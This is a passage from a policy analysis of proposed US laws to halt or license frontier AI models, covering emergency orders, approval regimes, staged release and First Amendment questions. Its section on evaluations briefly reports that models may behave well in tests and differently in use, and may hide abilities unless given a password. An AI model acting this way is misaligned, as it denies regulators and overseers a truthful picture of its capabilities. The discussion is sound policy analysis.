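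The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
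| By day 10 | The developer may ask for an expedited hearing |
| Within 30 days of that request | The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide |
| Seven days after the decision, or day 45 if sooner | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 90 days after a final order | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

If the Secretary misses the hearing deadline, the provisional order still lapses on day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. By contrast, a drug trial under a clinical hold stays stopped if the FDA is late. Delay under the bill therefore works against the regulator, and exposes the public to harm if the danger was real. Once a final order exists, however, the Secretary can renew it every 90 days without limit.

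The bill would give developers the following protections, none of which Anthropic had in June. At the hearing, the developer sees all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it, though the bill does not define "adequate". The order must describe the source of the danger, what would get the order lifted, and any repair that would remove the risk. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

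The final order needs a written finding of fact. It also needs a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. The emergency section doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a department that hadn't could issue a final order without the assessment.

The protections are weakest on independence, because the Secretary issues the order, picks the hearing officer and decides whether the order was right. No court can review a provisional order except on a constitutional claim, so a developer's model could be offline for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The banker Mallen faced a longer wait, but only after a grand jury had indicted him. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge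 can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill offers no compensation if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with sensitive details removed, but need not publish a provisional order. Congress receives a copy within three days. Customers would notice a shutdown long before the Secretary had to publish anything, and for the first 45 days they might again have to rely on the developer's account of it.

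The section would also be the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order issued for that reason. This looks like a direct response to the Fable 5 order, but the limit would apply only if the government gave that reason or could be shown to have acted on it. Officials could instead say that they were preventing foreign espionage and use export controls again.

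Trahan's later revision keeps the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision does not override stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. The change may have made the bill more attractive to Democrats but driven away its main Republican supporter.

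### Access, standards and licences

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, the least demanding of the bills, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill would not require government approval or make a developer fix what the NSA finds. The agency would share guidance, which the developer would not have to follow. Executive Order 14409 already offers a voluntary version, with up to 30 days' access.

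Warner's bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than its size. It covers a model that performs very well on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health and safety, or that someone could modify to do so. A new board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write and revise the tests. A capability-based definition suits a field in which small models keep catching up with large ones, but a developer may not know whether the bill covers its model until after running the tests.

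Developers would also have to enter their models in a public register before release. The NSA's reviews would be at least partly classified, and the bill does not specify how companies would take part in a classified review or settle disagreements about the results.

A developer that refuses access faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model remains available without the NSA's guidance. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, that minimum is less than 1% of daily revenue. The Attorney General must also give notice and wait seven days before enforcing the rule. A company could therefore release a model first, hand it over within those seven days, and perhaps pay no fine.

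The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. States could go further, as under the revised FRONTIER Act.

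The draft would also let CAISI regulate how models are developed. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, or the resources that go into them, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No other bill in the table deals directly with models that help build their successors.

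The weak point is timing, because the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait, given how fast the technology moves. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not have been much quicker. It gave officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing outside assessors, and the largest developers would then have had a year from the first licence to hire one. Under either law, officials would have largely just emergency powers for the first year and a half, with few test results to base an order on.

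In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process. In November, Beyer was still asking experts to comment on the text.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the strictest pre-release controls of these bills. Developers would need approval under a licensing system before they could release an advanced model. Licensed private organisations would do much of the checking, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Schiff's office presented the bill as part of a larger package of AI safety bills (Targeted News Service).

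Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how strong this power should be or who should run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws. Thune's involvement gave the bill the best chance of a vote in 2026, but its three sponsors had agreed on less than the sponsors of any bill that already had a text.

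### A flaw found ten days before launch

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model on day 10. On day 0 the testers find that it can plan and carry out a cyberattack that might do billions of dollars in damage.

Under Warner's bill, the testers work for the NSA, which has had the model for at least 11 days. They tell the developer what they found and recommend a repair, but nobody has to do anything else. The developer can postpone the launch or release the model on day 10 as planned, and either choice complies with the bill as long as it gave the NSA access. It might still wait because of its reputation, possible lawsuits and the chance that Commerce could impose export controls.

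Under the July FRONTIER Act, the testers work for a licensed private organisation hired by the developer. If they conclude that the flaw poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by day 3. The Secretary may then issue an order but does not have to, and if no order arrives by day 10, the planned launch date, this part of the bill does not stop the launch. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 4 and the developer asks for a hearing the same day, the decision is due by day 34, and the order lapses by day 41 unless the Secretary makes it final. A developer that repairs the flaw by day 6 could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer by day 20, ten days after the planned launch.

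The process is slower for a serious flaw that poses no imminent harm. If the flaw undermines an earlier clean assessment, the testers have seven days to report it, the developer has seven more to reply, and the testers have another seven to judge the reply. The developer's full response reaches the government by day 28, 18 days after the launch. The Attorney General could go to court sooner if releasing the model broke the developer's own published safety rules, but the developer largely decides what those rules are. The bill would work better if a serious finding automatically delayed the release until the testers had seen the repair.

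Under the MONITOR Act, a model cannot go on sale without approval, so the regulator does not need to issue an order to block it. A developer whose model has a flaw must fix it or persuade the regulator that it is tolerable before launch. If the regulator has no deadline, or faces no consequence for missing one, approval could take a long time even for a model with no flaws.

Under American drug law, a trial can go ahead unless the regulator objects, but selling a drug, which puts far more people at risk, requires approval. One reason to require approval for frontier models is that they can reach hundreds of millions of users in their first week. However, most releases are modest improvements on a model already in use, so a right to object may be more suitable for them. A law could require approval only for models that are clearly more capable than anything already available, and allow other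 releases if the regulator doesn't object by a deadline.

Either default depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a framework from OpenAI, argues that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If the office is understaffed, dangerous models will get through when it has to object in time to stop them, and safe models will be delayed when they need its approval. The paper also argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay its assessor, who would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster that the assessment failed to prevent, so the licence would be the main safeguard against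 dishonest assessments.

### Anthropic's draft and the case for a judge

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* says the bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

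The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The high threshold is an odd target for that criticism, since the July FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first, and a court may review the decision weeks later, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model online until the government wins in court.

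A judge is the best protection against an order like the one in June, and American consumer product law already relies on judges in this way. But a high standard of proof would rule out many sensible halts. With the figures from the earlier worked example and a 30% chance of a defect, a ten-day halt causes a loss of 50 units, while leaving the product on sale causes an expected loss of 150. A court that required more than a 50% chance of a defect would refuse the halt, adding 100 units to the expected loss.

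American judges can grant temporary orders within days without full proof. If the draft allowed such orders, they would reduce this loss. Alternatively, the draft could let Commerce halt a model for a few days on its own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The developer would get an independent decision while it still mattered, and the government would not have to prove its case before finishing the tests.

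Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for more than the leaked draft contained. His June essay had already called for a power to block dangerous models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, adds mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a power to block risky training. It also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

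These proposals are closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's own bill. If Anthropic now supports evaluators with real authority inside its offices, it could show this by including a provision for them in the rewritten draft.

David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks means that an established company is seeking rules that suit it. Compliance costs a small company proportionately more, and evaluators who learn their trade at Anthropic may come to see its methods as normal. But the leading developers, including Anthropic, would have to wait before using a stronger model, which would give their competitors two or three months to catch up. The charge fits the court requirement in the leaked draft better, because after the June order Anthropic had an obvious interest in making such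 orders harder to issue. Its competitors would get the same protection, however, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that they may want it.

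## Whether the medicines model fits frontier AI

A law that kept every new frontier model off the market until a regulator approved it would treat AI much as American law treats medicines. The idea has some unexpected support. Kevin Hassett, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after developers had shown them to be safe, "just like an FDA drug", though the White House soon played this down. Whether the approach could work for AI depends on why it worked for drugs.

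### What approval needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI* (2024) examines whether the medicines model fits frontier AI. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA. The paper defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. This combination leads firms to run more tests than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually demands more evidence than they would. It also gives a drug company a reason to be honest, because the company earns most from its newest products and will soon need the regulator's goodwill again.

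They identify six conditions that allow this to work for medicines:

1. The regulator can say what the product is. For a drug, it is a molecule.
2. The regulator knows which firms are developing such products.
3. Tests can detect the main harms and measure how likely they are. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, for example.
4. The regulator can see whether the tests took place.
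5. Firms cannot easily develop and sell a product in secret, partly because insurers will not pay for an unlisted drug.
6. The industry is small enough to oversee, and doctors and hospitals help enforce the rules.

### Where frontier AI fits badly

It is harder to define what a regulator is approving when the product is an AI model rather than a molecule. Developers and customers can train the model further or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous, so the regulator must decide which changes need new approval. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Approving the model alone would have ignored those safeguards, but approving each combination would require a new application every time Anthropic retrained a filter, as it did within three weeks in June.

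The harms from AI are also poorly understood. A drug regulator knows roughly what can go wrong and can count how often it does, but AI experts cannot put reliable probabilities on some dangers and may not have thought of others. "Red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its faults, may miss these because testers tend to check for disasters they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

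A drug's side effects fall mostly on the people who take it, but a model can help an attacker harm people in other countries who have never used it. Requiring approval in one country therefore protects its public less from AI than from medicines, especially if developers can move to a country with laxer rules. An abandoned model, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, can also remain dangerous because thieves could copy its weights and run it. The regulator may therefore need to control training as well as release.

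Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and the expense may keep the number of developers small. Carpenter's earlier *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested that those developers might also monitor one another, as Amazon did when it reported the Fable 5 jailbreak. Regulators also learn from experience. The US drug law of 1906 let officials act only after a product was on sale; Congress required review before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulation could likewise start with reporting duties and incident records. But they acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while the regulator is still learning.

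### Certifying a model in stages

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most detailed scheme, which draws more on aircraft certification than on medicines regulation. The scheme would cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

| Phase | Main work | What the developer needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer consults the regulator informally | A report of the computing power it plans to use |
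| Before training | The developer predicts the model's abilities at points during training, and sets up safety and security measures | Authorisation to train |
| Training | The developer tests the model at those points, and both sides plan the final tests | An agreed list of requirements, a test plan and the finished model |
| Compliance | The developer runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample | A certificate stating how it may deploy the model |
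| After deployment | The developer reports incidents and retests the model | Continued compliance, or the regulator may suspend or revoke the certificate |

Developers' predictions help officials notice when a model is turning out differently than expected, even if they cannot foresee every danger. For example, if a model unexpectedly matches the world's best models a third of the way through training, the regulator can pause the training.

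The list of requirements is the weakest part. Aviation rules are exact. Emergency lighting, for example, must last at least ten minutes. Nobody can yet write an equally checkable rule that a model must not help someone make a biological weapon. Salvador classes both writing the requirements and proving compliance as "deep" obstacles, meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work on them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a slower start, in which companies would first share their own test results, independent testers would then join in, and regulators might eventually authorise high-risk releases. That order is more realistic because the requirements do not exist yet.

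AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that FDA-style review suits particular uses of AI better than general models. A hiring tool or a diagnostic system has a known job, so a tester can check whether it does that job. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also wants developers to prove benefits, as drug makers must. Proposals that test only for danger lack this requirement, and a regulator cannot weigh a risk against a benefit that nobody has measured. But reviewing particular uses would not have caught the problem that worried officials in June, since a hacker can use a general model directly.

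### Evaluations as trial results

Clinical trials sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, because it predicts the outcomes patients care about and shows up sooner. AI evaluations are also surrogates, since they measure what a model can do in a test in the hope that this predicts the harm it would do in the world.

The statistics of safety testing are less reassuring for AI models than for drugs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If testers try 10,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and always fail, the same calculation puts the success rate below about 3 in 10,000. A million attempts after release could still succeed about 300 times. The calculation also assumes that attackers' attempts resemble the testers', but attackers share and repeat whatever works.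 Amazon got past Fable 5's filters within days of release, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing.

A molecule also acts the same way inside a trial and outside it, whereas Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may produce AI models that behave well in tests and differently in use. A dishonest developer could arrange this deliberately. Salvador gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million cars with software that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. The deception lasted until an employee told regulators about it. Researchers have shown that a model's abilities can similarly stay hidden unless it receives a password.

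Evaluations are therefore better at revealing danger than at proving safety. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test has the ability to do so, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. No confirmatory trial can follow, as one did for Makena, because nobody would run an experiment to see whether a model causes a catastrophe. So there is good reason to let regulators block a model when a test reveals a dangerous ability, but evaluations are a poor basis for certifying that a model is safe.

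### Releasing a model to growing groups

Drug trials usually start with a few dozen people, then expand to hundreds and then thousands. OpenAI similarly gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its public launch. A stage that small can find common faults but would probably miss rare ones. Suppose the companies held a combined 50,000 conversations a day with the model, and a serious fault appeared once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing the fault in those 13 days would be about 6%. After launch, at 100 million conversations a day, it would appear about ten times a day. Adding an intermediate stage of a million conversations a day for ten days would give a 63% chance of exposing the fault during that stage, before the public launch.

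Phased release is much less useful against deliberate misuse, because the trusted companies that get early access are unlikely to attempt it. Restricting a model to a few users also does not limit the harm the way a small drug trial does, because trial participants have consented and bear most of the risk themselves. One user with a capable hacking model could disable a hospital and endanger patients who never consented.

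Staged release still gives network defenders a head start. But the early users should include hired attackers, because otherwise the trial will leave out the most important group to test.

### Public weights and private use

Suspending an open-weight model can remove it from the developer's website and from companies that host it for others. This may inconvenience ordinary users, since running a large model themselves requires expensive hardware, but it does little to stop a capable attacker who already has a copy. Anyone with the weights can also train the safeguards away, so testing the model only with its safeguards in place is nearly worthless. *Certified Safe* calls for testers to use whatever techniques will be available after release, which for an open model includes further training.

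Because open release is permanent, an open model should also meet a higher standard. In the earlier worked example, a defect did 50 units of harm a day. That adds up to 500 units if a regulator finds the defect after ten days and shuts off a hosted model, but 50,000 if copies of an open model stay in use for 1,000 days. The defect would have to be a hundred times less likely in the open model for the two releases to have the same expected harm. Open release also has benefits, including independent research and competition, which may justify relaxing this standard somewhat.

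Salvador also rates unauthorised deployment, including secret use inside the company, as a deep challenge. A drug company gains little by secretly giving its staff an unapproved drug, but an AI company can use an unapproved model to write software or design its successor. If the model is valuable enough to make future approvals seem unimportant, the company may lose its usual incentive to stay on good terms with the regulator.

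An order that only bans sales would not stop a company from using a model internally. Salvador's proposals include controlling training itself, inspecting data centres, and protecting and rewarding employees who report violations. Inspectors can find a large training run more easily than they can tell what a finished model is doing on the company's own computers, so detecting violations there would depend heavily on those employees.

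### What users lose

When Califano suspended phenformin, patients had 90 days to change treatment, whereas Fable 5's users lost access within five hours. Most could turn to another model, but a firm such as Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, might not be able to switch overnight. Replacing a model may mean rewriting instructions and repeating tests, and the substitute may fail in unfamiliar ways.

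The cost of a halt grows as more people depend on the model. If the daily cost in the worked example rises from 5 units to 20 over a year, a suspension is justified only when the chance of a defect is at least 40%, up from 10%. AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's power over a firm is greatest before a product goes on sale and drops sharply afterwards. Both are reasons to do more checking before release. For models already in use, developers could keep the previous version running as a fallback, and regulators could let existing customers finish essential work unless the danger is too urgent.

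### Delay, incumbents and political misuse

Opponents argue that delays in approval also kill people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europe did, but not for high blood pressure until 1978. It also cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to drugs of this type. Officials are blamed when an approved drug does harm, but seldom when people die waiting for approval. The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model stays current.

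The comparison of timescales is misleading because the drug figure covers everything from discovery to approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. A 30-day review would take up 7% to 10% of a model's useful life, and customers would still have the previous model. But the argument about blame still holds, because an official who fears a scandal will always want one more test. A deadline therefore matters more than a promise to be quick.

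Opponents also say that approval protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and delays. Salvador considers this a shallow problem because only models with very expensive training would need approval. But he also warns that cheaper models keep catching up. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters had outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If the regulator lowers its threshold in response, smaller firms will need approval too. His two points are hard to reconcile unless the law exempts models that add nothing to what is already available. Incumbents can also gain influence by funding the regulator. By one estimate that AI Now Institute cites, applicants' fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency regularly reports to applicants on how it uses the money.

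The fear of political misuse became much more concrete in June. *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the president's rejection of licensing means nothing if a model released without clearance can face severe restrictions afterwards. The liberal Center for American Progress is also critical, objecting that the president took control of releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

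Supporters of a statute can fairly reply that all this happened without one. But a permanent approval office would also give a hostile president a simpler way to block an applicant, since officials could leave its application unanswered. The statute would need to prevent that. It would also need to define the agency's powers precisely because, as AI Now Institute notes, American courts since 2024 no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

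### Whether approval restrains speech

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop expression before it happens. Whether requiring approval for an AI model is a prior restraint depends partly on whether the model counts as speech.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the code engineers write to train a model, because people read and discuss it. It probably does not protect the weights, because they only instruct a machine. It probably does protect the model's answers, both because they are the user's speech and because the public has a right to receive information. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) adds that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data and designs safeguards. The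 Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions. A government that licensed only the weights would still face a First Amendment problem, because keeping a model off the market also blocks its answers.

The government's best response is that it regulates what a model does rather than the content of its output. Courts have often upheld limits on software because of its function. Testing whether a model can break into a network by itself fits this argument well. Testing whether it will explain how to make a virus more infectious comes closer to judging content, and the government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It could rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution.

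Salvador's requirements would also cover bias and misinformation. Those provisions would be the hardest to defend in court, because officials would be deciding which opinions and factual claims may appear in a model's output. A statute confined to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

### What Freedman v. Maryland requires

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the licensing procedure itself was unconstitutional. It held that a censorship scheme needs three safeguards:

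1. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court. Any restraint before the ruling may only preserve the status quo, and must be brief.
3. The court must decide promptly.

The justices pointed to a New York procedure as a possible model, in which the hearing came one day after the parties had set out their positions and the decision came within two days of the hearing.

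Mark and Scher think approval regulation for AI could meet these demands, along with a requirement for clear standards. But the medicines model conflicts with a basic requirement of *Freedman*, that the government go to court and prove its case. A drug maker must prove that its product is safe and, if the FDA refuses approval, must challenge the decision itself.

Later cases may soften the conflict. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sex-related businesses, three justices thought that deadlines and prompt review were enough, partly because a business that needs a licence has a strong incentive to sue. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a similar incentive. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require the *Freedman* procedure for park permits that did not depend on what people planned to say. How much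 protection a developer gets may therefore depend on whether the safety tests judge content.

Congress could write all three safeguards into a statute. It might give the regulator 30 days to test a model and either approve its release or sue. A judge would have to rule by day 45, in a closed hearing if the evidence was secret. If the regulator or the judge missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This would suit evaluations that can show a model is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. But a model could go on sale even if the testers were worried, as long as they had no proof of danger.

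The same safeguards would limit a suspension after release. The July FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be legally risky if *Freedman* applies, and the open-ended June order would be much harder to defend. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* extends the objection to the filters on the restored Fable 5, whose settings the Commerce Department reviewed in private without a published standard.

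Congress would still face First Amendment questions if it required only disclosure. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to publish information may also violate the amendment, with California as an early test.
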